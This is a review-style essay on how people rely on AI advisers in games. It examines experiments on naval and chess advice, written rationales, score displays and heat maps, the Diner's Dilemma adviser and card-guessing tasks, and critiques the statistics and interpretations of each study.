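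The player commands a naval force with five aircraft, which can defend the player's own carrier or attack the enemy's. Once a minute, for up to seven minutes, DefenseAI recommends how many aircraft should defend and OffenseAI recommends how many should attack. The player has 30 seconds to decide. Each aircraft can be used only once, for at most two minutes, so a player who launches all five together has none left for later. The score is the damage to the enemy's carrier minus the damage to the player's own.

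The advisers were neural networks trained by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error guided by rewards. Their advice was useful but flawed. DefenseAI recommended launching several defenders together as soon as enemies arrived, but players scored better when they launched defenders later and a few at a time. OffenseAI recommended attacking early. Attack timing mattered less than defence timing, so players generally had more to gain from correcting DefenseAI's advice.

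In Parakh and Feigh's experiment, each participant played two practice games and six test games. The analysis covered 26 of the 30 participants, excluding three who had played a different version and one who had misused the interface. Half of the 26 saw a confidence score beside each recommendation, a kind of display also tried in a card game. The main analysis pooled the two halves and gave no separate result for the display.

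After a bad game, players who had attacked early often attacked later in the next one, even when they left their defensive strategy unchanged. After a good game, they were more likely to keep attacking early. The result of a game had a statistically significant effect on changes in attack timing (p = 0.002). Players thus departed from OffenseAI's advice when changing their defence would have helped more.

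Heavy defeats also made players more cautious. After a score of −4 or worse, they moved towards stronger or earlier defence more than after a score of +4 or better (p = 0.043). Parakh and Feigh found no reliable difference between milder losses and milder wins. For players who were already defending promptly, extra caution was the wrong adjustment.

Parakh and Feigh interpret the changes in attack timing as a sign that players blamed one adviser for losses that came mainly from following the other. That is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. A player might delay the attack to keep aircraft in reserve, as Parakh and Feigh suggest, without believing that OffenseAI had made a mistake. After every game, participants rated their trust in each adviser and said whether either had given a completely incorrect suggestion. Analysing those answers would test for blame more directly, but Parakh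 and Feigh did not do this.

The sample is also small. Judging from the published standard errors, the main test of attack timing used about 27 transitions from one game to the next, only two of which began with a late attack in a bad game. The experiment cannot separate the effect of the advisers' skill from that of the game's difficulty, because players had the poorly trained advisers only in the easy games.

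### Why late feedback makes calibration harder

Confidence is well calibrated when it matches performance. If a player is 80% sure of each of 100 moves, about 80 of them should be right. To improve their calibration, players have to learn which of their decisions were right. They learn much less about this from a delayed score than from being told whether each move was right.

In the naval game, a player can receive 14 recommendations, two at each of seven decisions, before seeing the final score. Players can watch the damage to both carriers during the game, but that damage may result from several earlier decisions. They can't tell from a low score alone which adviser to trust less.

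For example, suppose a player who follows both advisers scores −5, and that attacking later would add 1 point while defending later would add 6. The experiment displayed every negative score as zero, so a player who attacks later improves to −4 but sees zero in the closing message both times. If the player had defended later instead, they would have scored +1 and seen that the change helped.

Changes in difficulty can mislead players further. The test games were not equally hard, so someone who made a useless change after a medium game might score better in the next one because it was easy. The better score would look like proof that the change had worked, and the player might keep distrusting the wrong adviser.

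Feedback can improve calibration without changing how confident people are on average. In *Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits*, a 2025 experiment without an adviser, participants tried to tell a human-written text from an AI-written one. Average confidence was 4.2 out of 7 with feedback and 4.3 without. Participants who felt sure were usually right if they had received feedback, while the most certain participants in the group without feedback did worse than chance.

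An older experiment with decision aids gives weaker support. In the 2019 study *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, participants who received feedback had an average confidence of 4.0 with the better aid and 3.3 with the worse one. Without feedback, the averages were 3.2 and 3.0. Feedback seems to have helped participants tell the aids apart, but the gap in confidence between the aids was not significantly larger with feedback than without it, so feedback may have just raised confidence with both aids.

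Immediate feedback can also limit an adviser's influence on people's self-confidence. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) found that users' self-confidence drifted towards the confidence an AI expressed, but less so when they learned immediately whether each decision was correct. Without that feedback, a confident AI can make users more confident even when they or the AI are wrong.

Even so, quick and accurate feedback is not enough by itself to prevent overconfidence. The Association for Psychological Science's *Is Overconfidence Avoidable?* discusses two 2025 studies by Heck and colleagues, who found that tournament chess players remained overconfident despite years of precise, public feedback. Delayed feedback can't fully explain poor calibration. A chess game's result comes after the moves are played, so it might not teach a player which ones to doubt, but a rating is direct evidence of overall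 strength, and these players still overestimated theirs.

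## Explaining moves with words, scores and board displays

A player who sees only a recommended move has little basis for deciding whether to trust it. Designers have therefore tried explaining moves with sentences, charts of a program's scores or coloured pieces on the board. The percentages in the Connect Four study were a simple explanation of this kind, and they had no effect on players' skill or choices.

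An explanation might help people play better, help them predict what the AI will do, or change whether they accept its advice. It can affect one of these outcomes without affecting the others. For example, a player who learns that an engine always grabs undefended pawns might predict its moves well without getting any better at chess. Another player might accept every move that comes with a reason, good or bad, and be unable to predict any of them. Only accepting advice counts as reliance, and board-game experiments on explanations seem to have measured it least.

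### From an engine's evaluation to a sentence

Das and Chernova (2020), in *Leveraging Rationales to Improve Human Task Performance*, tested whether written reasons improve people's play. They use "rationale" to mean a reason that makes sense to a non-expert, even if it doesn't describe how the program reached its choice.

Their method starts from Stockfish's evaluation function, which at the time combined more than 100 weighted factors. For example, "Mobility" measured how many legal moves a player had, and "Passed" measured whether a pawn could safely keep advancing towards the far side of the board, where it can become a queen.

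Raw factor values are hard to compare because some are large in almost every position. Suppose Stockfish recommends pushing a pawn to g6, with a mobility value of 0.9 and a passed-pawn value of 0.7. If mobility averages 0.6 across many positions with a standard deviation of 0.5, then 0.9 is only 0.6 standard deviations above average. If the passed-pawn value averages 0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.3, then 0.7 is 2 standard deviations above average. The passed-pawn value is more unusual, so that factor goes to the top of the list. Das and Chernova calculated their averages and standard deviations from 120 randomly generated positions.

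The program then keeps the few highest factors and fits them into a sentence template. In the invented position, the player might read, "Moving the pawn to g6 helps you win because the pawn can safely advance and become a queen." A factor that counts against a move produces a negative sentence. The program also gives such a warning when a player proposes a move ranked in the bottom third of the legal moves.

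Stockfish's evaluation had no factor for checkmate, the goal of the game, so Das and Chernova made a second version that added expert knowledge. It also looked for a capture or check on the next move, and for checkmate on the next move or soon after, and ranked these above the engine's own factors.

### Three days of endgames

Das and Chernova recruited 68 people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid online tasks. All had passed a short test on the rules of chess. The researchers excluded eight who missed a day or won every game, which left 60 people in four conditions:

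- **No help:** participants simply played.
- **Hints:** the board highlighted the best move in colour.
- **Engine rationales:** participants saw the highlighted move and a reason drawn from Stockfish's factors.
- **Fuller rationales:** participants saw the highlighted move and a reason drawn from both Stockfish's factors and the expert knowledge.

On each of three consecutive days, participants played three diagnostic games without help, three instructional games with the help for their condition, and three more diagnostic games. Every game was an endgame with at most 12 pieces, winnable in fewer than five moves with perfect play. Participants had ten moves to win against Stockfish at full strength. Those who received help saw about 18 recommendations a day.

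The researchers scored only the diagnostic games, so the results measure how well people played on their own. One measure was the percentage of games won, with half credit for a draw or for running out of moves. The other was average move quality, based on each move's rank among the legal moves. If a position has N legal moves and the chosen one is k-th from the bottom, the move scores 100(k − 1)/(N − 1). With 21 legal moves, the best scores 100, the second best 95 and the worst 0.

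The conditions did not differ significantly in games won on the first day, but differences emerged over the next two days, and the group with fuller rationales improved most. That group won more games and played better-ranked moves than the group without help. It also won significantly more games than the hints group, but did not play significantly better-ranked moves. Engine rationales alone were not significantly better than hints or no help, and hints were no better than no help.

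The fuller rationales did not significantly outperform the engine rationales, so the experiment doesn't show that the added knowledge made the difference. With about 15 people in each condition, the experiment could have missed a sizeable effect. The fuller rationales also pointed out imminent checkmates, in games that participants had to win within a few moves. Some of the benefit may have come from directing beginners' attention to the goal, which a one-line instruction might have done as well.

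The ranking measure ignores how much a mistake affects the game's outcome, which may explain why the comparison with hints gave a mixed result. In an endgame, the second-best move can score 95 and still give up a won game, so a group could win more often by avoiding a few decisive mistakes while its average rank hardly changed.

Players in the instructional games could ignore the highlighted moves, but Das and Chernova did not analyse how often they did. Such an analysis could have measured under-reliance but not over-reliance, because Stockfish recommended the best move each time.

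### Reasons that carry no information

Any sentence beside a move may make the advice seem more considered, regardless of its content. In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) tried to separate the effect of an explanation's content from the effect of merely having one. Their participants practised two chess tactics, the fork and the pin. In a fork, one piece attacks two others at once. In a pin, a piece can't move without exposing a more valuable one behind it.

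When a participant made a wrong move in practice, the program recommended the right one. One group saw no explanation, another saw an uninformative one, such as "This move is the most advantageous," and a third saw an informative one, which for the same puzzle was "This forks the king and rook with your pawn." The researchers wrote all the explanations. Participants then solved five test puzzles without help, so this experiment, too, measured independent play.

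The score for a puzzle was 1/√(moves × seconds), which rewards speed as well as accuracy. The average in the test was 0.129 with informative explanations, 0.110 with none and 0.102 with empty ones. Each puzzle took two correct moves, so these averages are equivalent to solving one without a mistake in about 30, 41 and 48 seconds. The group given informative explanations scored significantly higher than the group given empty ones (p = 0.024), but not significantly higher than the group given none.

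During practice, the group given empty explanations had the highest average, 0.130, significantly above the group given no explanations. Its average fell by about a fifth once the help stopped. Perhaps the empty sentence made participants quicker to follow the recommendation without teaching them anything. If so, it might make them equally quick to follow a bad recommendation, but the program recommended only correct moves.

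Participants in the three groups reported similar satisfaction, and those who read informative explanations did not rate their explanatory power any higher. A survey alone would have missed the difference in play. The test scores need some caution because they describe only people who made a reasonable effort. Shymanski and colleagues discarded 163 of 371 test attempts because they were unfinished, took more than five minutes or contained more than ten mistakes.

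### Fluent reasons from language models

Das and Chernova's method needs an engine whose evaluation has named parts. Stockfish 18, the current version in 2026, evaluates positions with a neural network, which doesn't readily supply a list of reasons. A language model can write a reason for any move, but *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (Press and Golubev, 2026) found that such reasons often fail in closely related positions.

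Press and Golubev took 100 positions from master-level games and used Stockfish to play on from the best move and from a weaker one. Each language model saw four of the resulting positions from each continuation and had to name features that distinguished the two sets. They then tested the features on 24 new positions: eight reached after the best move, eight after the weaker move, and eight after the best move and a later mistake that lost the advantage. A feature's score was its lowest accuracy across the three groups.

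One proposed feature was a black pawn on d6. The pawn was there after the best move and not after the weaker one, but it was also there in a similar position where the advantage had disappeared. A player who took the pawn as the reason for the move would learn an accurate fact about the board but not why the move was good.

When asked directly for features, Anthropic's Fable 5 averaged 3.1% and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 6.2%. When the models first collected features, kept those more common in winning positions than in losing ones, and then chose from them, their scores rose to 29.6% and 20.5%, which is still low.

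Fifteen titled players then compared pairs of explanations and chose the better one. They preferred the explanation from the tested collection in 59.9% of 232 choices, with a 95% confidence interval of 48.5 to 70.9%, which includes 50%, or no preference. When two of them judged the same pair, they agreed only 63% of the time.

Titled players' preferences between explanations are relevant to reliance, even though they don't measure play, prediction or acceptance of advice. If these players often disagree about which of two reasons for a move is better, a club player probably can't identify a poor reason from its wording. Ciancarini and Pareschi likewise argue that researchers should assess whether an explanation is correct, and whether it reflects how the program chose the move, separately from how fluent it is.

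### Three displays of the same scores

A display can also show the program's own numbers instead of words. *Explanations and Processes to Enable Humans to Assess AI* (Dodge, 2022) describes three such displays for a game on a board of nine columns and four rows. Players take turns claiming a square, and four in a row wins.

For each of the 36 squares, a neural network estimates the chances of a win, a loss and a draw if the program plays there. The square's score is the chance of a win minus the chance of a loss, so a square with a 60% chance of winning and a 25% chance of losing scores 0.35. The program then picks one of the highest-scoring squares, with a little randomness. The displays arrange these scores differently:

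- **Scores through time** has a column for each of the program's decisions, with 36 marks placed higher or lower according to their scores. The chosen square is in the program's colour. A user can read whether the program's prospects are improving and whether it chose a square near the top.
- **Scores on the board** has 36 small charts laid out like the board, each following one square through the game. A user can read which areas the program rates highly and when a particular square gained or lost value.
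- **Scores from best to worst** puts the 36 scores for the latest decision in descending order, with earlier decisions in grey. If the line drops steeply after the first mark, one square stands out. If it starts flat, several squares are almost equally good.

Pointing at a square on the board highlights its scores in the display, and pointing at a score highlights its square.

These displays show how highly the program rated a move but not why. A user can see that a square scored 0.35 without learning that it blocks the opponent or builds towards two lines of four. The numbers may also be wrong. Dodge notes that the network learned from only ten simulated games per possible move, which made its estimates noisy, yet the display plots a poor estimate just as precisely as a good one.

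### Predicting the program's next move

Dodge created the displays to help people judge which of several programs played best. Koujalgi, Anderson and colleagues (2025), in *How to Measure Human-AI Prediction Accuracy in Explainable AI Systems*, used them to measure how well people predict a program's moves. Their 86 participants, none of whom studied computer science, were in eight groups. Each group saw a different combination of the three displays, with one group seeing none. After watching the program play three games, participants predicted four of its moves in another.

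Counting only exact answers showed almost nothing about the displays, because the positions were so hard or so easy that the displays could make little difference. Of the 86 participants, 10 got the first prediction right, 3 the second, 3 the third and 80 the fourth. On the second, 62% named the same wrong square.

Koujalgi and colleagues therefore used the program's scores to give partial credit. Loss in rank is how many places the participant's square ranked below the program's choice. Loss in value is the difference between the two squares' scores. The program scored its best and second-best squares at 0.212 and 0.201 for the first prediction, and at 0.244 and 0.201 for the second. Naming the second-best square gives a loss in rank of one in both cases, but the loss in value is about four times as large for the second prediction (0.043) as for the first (0.011).

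The average loss in rank was 4.4 places without any display and between 3.9 and 4.6 with every display or combination but one. Participants who saw scores on the board together with scores ordered from best to worst averaged 5.9, mainly because they missed by an average of 15.4 places on the first prediction.

That was the only significant difference (p = 0.042), and it may be a fluke, since there were many chances to find a significant result across four predictions and several ways of scoring them. With only about 11 people per group, the study can't rule out a moderate benefit from any of the displays, but it found no sign of one and no evidence that adding more displays helps.

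Hamid, Moussaoui and colleagues (2024), in *Inclusive Design of AI's Explanations*, measured both prediction and understanding. All 69 participants saw the three displays, and 35 of them used an interface with several additions, including exact percentages and a list of the top five squares from the program's previous decision. These 35 described the program's behavior better, scoring 129 on average against 109 for the others. But their predictions were slightly worse, with an average loss in value of 0.126 against 0.113.

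The evidence for both differences is weak. For understanding, the researchers used a one-sided test, which checks only for an improvement, and found p = 0.049. A two-sided test would give about 0.10. For prediction, p was 0.089.

In one position, the list could mislead participants because it ranked squares for the program's last move, and the opponent's reply had since changed the position. Only 8 of the 35 participants with the list correctly predicted the next move, compared with 20 of the 34 without it. Hamid and colleagues call this a nuanced case of over-reliance. Participants used an accurate record of an earlier decision to predict a later one, a purpose it did not suit. This differs from accepting wrong advice, because the list recommended nothing.

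### Heat maps and arrows

A heat map, or saliency map, colours the pieces that matter most to a move. A common way to make one is to remove a piece, have the engine re-evaluate the position, and see what changes. But removing a queen changes almost everything, so the map may highlight the queen even when it has no part in the move.

In *Explain Your Move*, Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019) designed a map to avoid this. It combines two numbers for each piece. Δp measures how much removing the piece reduces the chosen move's advantage over the alternatives. K is close to 1 if the removal barely changes how those alternatives compare with each other, and close to 0 if it changes this a lot. The piece's importance is 2KΔp / (K + Δp), which is small if either number is small. With a Δp of 0.6, a piece gets 0.72 if K is 0.9 but only 0.17 if K is 0.1.

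Forty players rated between 1600 and 2000 tried 15 chess puzzles. For each puzzle they saw the new map, one of two older kinds of map, or no map. The study measured their play while the display was in view.

| Display | Puzzles solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| No map | 56.7% | 78 seconds |
| New map | 72.4% | 67 seconds |
| Older map by Greydanus and colleagues | 40.8% | 71 seconds |
| Older map by Iyer and colleagues | 24.6% | 102 seconds |

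The new map helped players, while both older ones left them worse off than no map. Puri and colleagues describe the map by Iyer and colleagues as marginally better than none, but in their own figures, players who saw it solved less than half as many puzzles as those with no map. The map by Greydanus and colleagues often coloured pieces unrelated to the tactic, which confused players.

A good map of the winning move also reveals part of the answer, because a player who knows which three pieces matter has far fewer moves to consider. The experiment therefore shows that a heat map can work as a hint, but not that it helps players judge a recommendation.

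Heat maps did not improve prediction in an experiment that Koujalgi and colleagues reanalysed. The experiment involved 124 people and a simpler game, in which a tank attacks one of four areas. Participants saw heat maps, bar charts of the program's estimated rewards, both or neither. The groups did not differ significantly in loss in rank or loss in value.

Chess sites often use arrows to show a recommended move, and sometimes the moves expected to follow. These arrows could help a player understand a move whose benefit comes later, but only if the player can follow the sequence. *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans* (2025) concludes that engines' recommended sequences are often too demanding for most players, particularly non-experts. An arrow shows where a piece will go, but not why the opponent has nothing better than the expected reply. Das and Chernova suggested testing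 animations of future moves, with and without rationales. No study seems to have tested whether arrows or heat maps change players' acceptance of both right and wrong moves.

### How an explanation can make a bad move persuasive

A system can produce rationales and heat maps for bad moves as easily as for good ones. Das and Chernova's fuller rationales put captures and checks near the top of the list. If a weakened engine recommended taking a pawn with the queen, and the opponent could then capture the queen, the player might read that the move wins a pawn. That would be true and easy to check, but it would distract the player from the loss of the queen.

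A heat map can fail to highlight the piece that refutes a move. In an invented position, a weak engine recommends that White's rook leave its back row to take a knight, but fails to detect that Black's rook can then give checkmate on that row. Removing the knight removes the reason for the move, so the map colours the knight brightly. By the engine's evaluation, removing Black's rook helps White about equally whatever White plays, so the rook stays pale. The map accurately reflects the engine's evaluation, but it draws the player's attention away from the threat.

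A propose-then-revise experiment could detect this effect if some of the advice were wrong. Ideally, the wrong moves would be an engine's real mistakes, shown with the explanations its method would normally produce, because obviously bad moves would be too easy to reject.

Interpreting the results requires knowing how often the advice is wrong. Suppose a display raises players' acceptance of right advice from 50% to 70%, and of wrong advice from 40% to 60%. It makes players follow all advice more often without helping them tell right advice from wrong. The table shows how many right final moves they would make in 100 disagreements in which exactly one side is right.

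| Adviser right | Player right | Right final moves without display | Right final moves with display |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 50 | 70 |
| 80 | 20 | 52 | 64 |
| 50 | 50 | 55 | 55 |
| 20 | 80 | 58 | 46 |

This display would lead to 20 extra right moves in an experiment that used only right advice, but 12 fewer in one that used mostly wrong advice. Reporting relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance separately avoids this problem, because the first would rise from 50 to 70% and the second would fall from 60 to 40%, whatever the mix of right and wrong advice.

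Another group should see a sham display, the visual equivalent of Shymanski and colleagues' empty explanations. A sham heat map could colour the same number of pieces as the real one, but choose them at random. If players accept more advice with the sham map than with no map, some of the effect comes from the colouring itself. The real map helps players judge advice only if they accept more right moves with it than with the sham, without also accepting more wrong ones.

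## A dining game and two card games

A chess player who rejects advice may be overconfident, or may have seen something the adviser missed. These are hard to tell apart when participants have had different amounts of practice. In a game that almost nobody has played, the experimenter can teach everyone the same rules, decide what each player sees, and test their understanding before showing any advice.

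### Three diners and a shared bill

In the Diner's Dilemma, three people eat together day after day and split the bill equally. Each orders either a hot dog or a lobster. A player's points for the meal are the quality of their dish divided by their share of the bill. Schaffer, O’Donovan and colleagues (2019), in *I Can Do Better Than Your AI*, used these payoffs:

| What the other two order | Player orders hot dog | Player orders lobster |
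|---|---|---|
| Two hot dogs | 20.00 | 24.00 |
| One hot dog, one lobster | 12.00 | 17.14 |
| Two lobsters | 8.57 | 13.33 |

These numbers fit a lobster that is twice as good as a hot dog and costs three times as much. In any single round, a diner earns more by ordering lobster, whatever the others order, because the other two diners pay two thirds of its price. But if all three order lobster, they get 13.33 points each, compared with 20 if they all order hot dogs.

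The other two diners were programs that tended to copy the player's previous order, so the best dish depended on how reliably they did so. If they copy a hot dog 90% of the time and a lobster 80% of the time, always ordering hot dogs averages about 18.4 points a round and always ordering lobster about 15.0. If they copy a lobster only 20% of the time, always ordering lobster averages 21.4, because the others mostly order hot dogs and help pay for the player's lobster.

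Participants played three games of 55 to 60 rounds without knowing how long each would last. The programs' habits changed between games. Lobster was the best choice in the first and third games, and hot dogs were best in the second.

### An adviser with adjustable errors

The adviser, called the Dining Guru, was a simple statistical program represented by a drawing. It estimated the copying rates from past orders, calculated the expected points for each dish and recommended the better one. Players saw the recommendation only if they moved the mouse over the Guru. The researchers told players the advice might be wrong and they were free to ignore it.

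Each of the 529 participants, recruited through Mechanical Turk, had one of 12 versions of the Guru. The versions differed in three ways:

- **Explanation:** half of the versions displayed a bar chart of the expected points for each dish, and half gave only the recommendation.
- **Automation:** the automated Guru estimated the copying rates itself. The manual one gave no advice until the player had entered estimates with two sliders.
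- **Error:** the Guru used accurate estimates, or ones that the program shifted at random by up to 25 or up to 50 percentage points. A shift of up to 25 points could turn a true rate of 65% into anything from 40 to 90%. With shifts of up to 50 points, the recommendation changed almost every round.

Schaffer and colleagues compared the participants with simulations of the Guru playing alone. The table shows how often each made the best choice.

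| Game | Guru, no added error | Guru, up to 25 points | Guru, up to 50 points | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 92% | 75% | 63% | 70% |
| Second | 65% | 62% | 56% | 46% |
| Third | 79% | 69% | 60% | 62% |
| All | 78% | 68% | 60% | 59% |

Schaffer and colleagues concluded that participants were better off on average following the Guru, regardless of its errors. This is clear for the two better versions, but for the worst one it depends on a difference of one percentage point. Participants beat that version in two of the three games, so mostly ignoring it was hardly a mistake.

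### Claimed familiarity and tested knowledge

Before playing, participants rated how familiar they were with the Diner's Dilemma and similar games. After the training, they took an 11-question test on prices, payoffs and strategy, scoring 8.1 on average.

Schaffer and colleagues intended the familiarity rating to measure how much participants overrated themselves, since there is no real community of Diner's Dilemma players. Participants who claimed more familiarity scored worse on the test (correlation of −0.30) and made the best choice slightly less often (−0.10).

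They also followed the Guru less. Judging from the published estimates, a participant one standard deviation above average in claimed familiarity followed it about 7 percentage points less often. Yet participants who claimed more familiarity said afterwards that they trusted the Guru more, so measuring only trust would have led to the wrong conclusion about which players relied on the advice.

Schaffer and colleagues suggest that participants may have been polite because they knew researchers were evaluating them, or that they may have thought the Guru was good but that they were better. Another possibility is that some people agree with most statements in a questionnaire. They would report high familiarity and high trust, and if they were answering carelessly, they would probably do badly on the test too. The researchers removed participants who gave the same answer to every question, but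 this would miss some people who agreed with most statements but not all.

The best-known figure from the experiment comes from its publicity. In the U.S. Army Research Laboratory's *Most people overlook artificial intelligence despite flawless advice* (2019), Schaffer said that two thirds of decisions disagreed with the AI, regardless of how many errors it made. The average rate of agreement was 33%. But there were only two dishes, so a player who never looked at the Guru and tossed a coin would have agreed with it about half of the time. To disagree in two thirds of the rounds, participants would have had to go against the advice deliberately. More likely, many of those rounds counted as disagreement because the player hadn't opened the advice.

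If so, the figure doesn't distinguish between not opening the advice and rejecting it. Participants who claimed more familiarity opened the advice less often, which may account for much of their lower agreement. The experiment also didn't record what participants would have chosen before seeing the advice, so its data can't be used to calculate a switch rate or separate over-reliance from under-reliance.

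The claim that errors made no difference holds only for the automated Guru. Participants followed the manual Guru less when it made more errors. Entering the estimates themselves may have helped them notice when a recommendation didn't fit. The headline's "flawless advice" also overstates the Guru's accuracy. Even without added error, the Guru missed the best dish in 22% of simulated rounds, mostly early in a game, when there were too few orders to estimate the other diners' habits.

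### What explanations did for confident players

Explanations had no overall effect on how often participants followed the Guru. But among the quarter of participants who claimed the least familiarity, agreement rose from about 30% without the bar chart to about 40% with it. Schaffer and colleagues found no significant change in the other three quarters.

The bar chart seems to have done some harm among the quarter of participants who claimed the most familiarity. During the second game, the researchers hid the display and asked participants to estimate how often they had ordered hot dogs and how often each of the other diners had copied them. In this group, those with explanations gave less accurate estimates than those without.

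Schaffer and colleagues suggest that the chart overloaded the confident participants with information. They also call the result automation bias, meaning that people stop paying attention because a machine is doing the work, but this explanation fits less well. The confident participants didn't follow the Guru more when they had explanations, so there is no sign that they accepted more wrong advice.

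The manual Guru made players do more of the work, but Schaffer and colleagues found that confident players did not use it more than the automated one. If anything, they used it less.

The displays may also have affected what participants learned. Rodriguez, Schaffer and colleagues (2019), in *Knowledge Complacency and Decision Support Systems*, analysed 529 players of the same game, apparently the same people, who took the knowledge test again at the end. The average score rose from 73.5% to 77.3%, but explanations, manual control and large errors each lowered the final score by roughly half a standard deviation compared with a plain, accurate, automated Guru. The harm from explanations and manual control is surprising because the researchers had expected both to help people learn.

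### Newer evidence on self-declared experts

Comparing how well people think they did with how well they actually did measures overconfidence more directly than familiarity with an obscure game does. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) used this comparison to study people who overestimate their own performance, and concluded that this illusion of competence can keep them from relying on AI appropriately.

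The split between trust and behaviour also appeared outside games. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), 240 people discussed investments with an AI. The 88 who described themselves as advanced or expert investors rated it higher on moral trust than the others did but felt less influenced by it. They also changed their rankings of the investments less, though that difference was not statistically significant. The study therefore supports Schaffer and colleagues' findings about people's stated views of an adviser more firmly than their findings about the use of its advice.

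*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026), a study of an AI that sometimes withholds its advice, found that self-declared experts in the control group became less willing to accept advice as the study went on. They might have been right to resist if they had found the adviser unhelpful, but bad experiences don't easily explain the decline. How often they had disagreed with the AI did not predict how much of its advice they accepted later, and the decline was, if anything, larger among those who had disagreed with it less. Greater accuracy could also justify resistance, but it can't be the reason in the dining game, where the participants who claimed the most familiarity played worse.

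### Random advice from a person or a machine

Players may also respond to who they think is advising them. An experimenter can test this by giving everyone equally good advice and changing only the adviser's label. Sharan and Romano (2020), in *The effects of personality and locus of control on trust in humans*, changed the label and also made the advice worthless.

The 171 volunteers saw four cards numbered from 0 to 9 and guessed whether a fifth, face-down card was higher or lower than the fourth. Except in a control group, an arrow pointed to one of the two answers. One group believed that the arrows came from earlier participants, and another that they came from an AI algorithm analysing the pattern of numbers. In reality, a program randomly chose the cards, the arrows and whether each guess was marked right or wrong.

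Sharan and Romano measured how many of the ten arrows each participant agreed with, how long they took to answer, and how much they said they trusted the suggestions on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Supposed source | Agreement, out of 10 | Trust rating | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier participants | 4.58 | 2.16 | 13.1 seconds |
| AI algorithm | 5.02 | 2.53 | 11.6 seconds |
| No suggestion | n/a | n/a | 19.3 seconds |

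Sharan and Romano interpret the higher agreement and trust in the AI group as evidence that people prefer advice from algorithms. The trust ratings modestly support this. The agreement scores are less convincing, because someone who ignored random arrows would agree with five out of ten on average, and the AI group agreed at that rate. The other group agreed slightly less often, which suggests that they were a little inclined to go against other people, not that anyone was following the AI.

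The difference in agreement was also statistically weak. The published p-value of 0.043 comes from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.085. Response times did not differ significantly across the three groups as a whole, or between the human and AI labels.

Players had good reason to ignore the arrows. If the fourth card is a 2, seven of the ten possible numbers are higher and two are lower, so "higher" is the better guess whichever way the arrow points. Several participants suspected that the arrows were arbitrary. Players could not learn from the feedback either, because it was random and good guesses were punished as often as bad ones.

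Sharan and Romano found that personality explained little of participants' agreement with the arrows. None of the "Big Five" traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) predicted it. They also measured locus of control, the extent to which people believe that they, rather than luck or other people, determine what happens to them. Participants who felt more in control agreed with slightly fewer arrows, but this relationship accounted for only about 3% of the variation and was not significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.083). Participants who felt more in control also gave lower trust ratings, as did more neurotic participants, and these relationships were somewhat stronger.

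Trust ratings again predicted behaviour poorly. Across both groups, people who reported more trust tended to agree with more arrows, with a correlation of 0.22. But in the published averages for the AI group, participants with higher trust agreed with fewer arrows (4.59) than those with lower trust (5.40). There were ten random arrows per person, so neither pattern is strong evidence.

### An AI that states its confidence

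In the other card game, the advice contained real information. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025), in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, showed players 21 of the 65 red and black cards in a pile. The program then drew a card at random from the whole pile, and players guessed its colour.

The game followed the propose-then-revise design. Players stated how confident they were that the card was red, from 0 to 100%, and made a first guess. They then saw the AI's confidence that it was red and could revise their confidence and their guess. In the researchers' example, a player starts at 23%, sees that the AI is at 69% and moves to 30%, which still favours black. A correct final guess earned a point, worth 12 pence, and a wrong one lost a point. These confidence ratings were about a single guess, whereas players in the experiment by Chong and colleagues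 rated their general ability after each chess puzzle.

The researchers fixed the AI's confidence levels in advance rather than training a model, and made them perfectly calibrated. For each of the 12 levels, they prepared two piles, one with more red cards than the level implied and one with fewer by the same amount, so that the two errors cancelled out. Each player faced all 24 piles.

Calibration alone doesn't guarantee that advice is easy to use. An earlier paper by the same researchers, *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2023), argues that the AI's confidence should also be aligned with the person's own. A sensible player leans more towards red when either number goes up. This works only if red really is at least as likely when both numbers are higher, or when one is higher and the other is the same. The alignment error measures how badly this fails. If h and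 a are the player's and the AI's confidence in one situation, and h′ and a′ are at least as high in another, the error is

P(red | a, h) − P(red | a′, h′)

whenever that difference is positive. The maximum alignment error is the largest such difference in the game.

To change the alignment, the researchers biased which cards players saw. Suppose the AI gives a 54% chance of red for each of two piles, one with 40 red cards (an actual chance of 62%) and one with 30 (46%). These piles are a made-up example. In the study, a card of the favoured colour was four times as likely to appear at each draw as a card of the other colour. The table gives the approximate average number of red cards among the 21 a player would see.

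| Bias in the visible cards | Pile with 40 red cards | Pile with 30 red cards |
|---|---|---|
| Towards the AI's number | 7 | 15 |
| None | 13 | 10 |
| Away from the AI's number | 18 | 4 |

With cards biased towards the AI's number, a player who sees 7 red cards out of 21 leans towards black, though the pile is mostly red. A player who sees 15 red cards leans towards red, though the pile is mostly black. The AI's number is 54% in both cases, so it doesn't alert the player to the error. The more confident the player is in red, the less likely red is, and the alignment error is about 15 percentage points. Without bias, or with cards biased away from the AI's number, the player's confidence rises and falls with the true chance of red.

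### How the four groups differed

About 100 people played in each of four groups. Three groups had the biases in the table. The fourth saw cards biased towards the AI's original number, but the researchers had used data from 302 other players to correct the number the AI displayed. The next table compares how often players' final guess was the more common colour in the pile. It gives each group's difference, in percentage points, from the group whose cards were biased towards an uncorrected AI.

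| Group | Maximum alignment error | After a wrong first guess | After a right first guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towards the AI | 0.20 | reference | reference |
| No bias | 0.06 | +15 | −2 |
| Away from the AI | 0.10 | +16 | −1 |
| Towards the AI, corrected | 0.12 | +2 | +2 |

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez found that better alignment helped players recover from wrong first guesses but made almost no difference when their first guesses were right. The gains of 15 and 16 points are large, and each has an estimated error of only 3 points.

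It is less clear that alignment itself caused them. With the earlier pile of 30 red cards, a player might see 15 red ones and wrongly guess red. In the group with cards biased towards the AI, the AI's estimate might be 54%, which supports the mistake. In the group with cards biased away from it, a player could see the same cards from that pile, but the AI's estimate would be below the true 46%, such as 38%, which contradicts the mistake. Anyone who gave the AI some weight would correct more wrong guesses in the second group, because the AI was more often right when the player was wrong.

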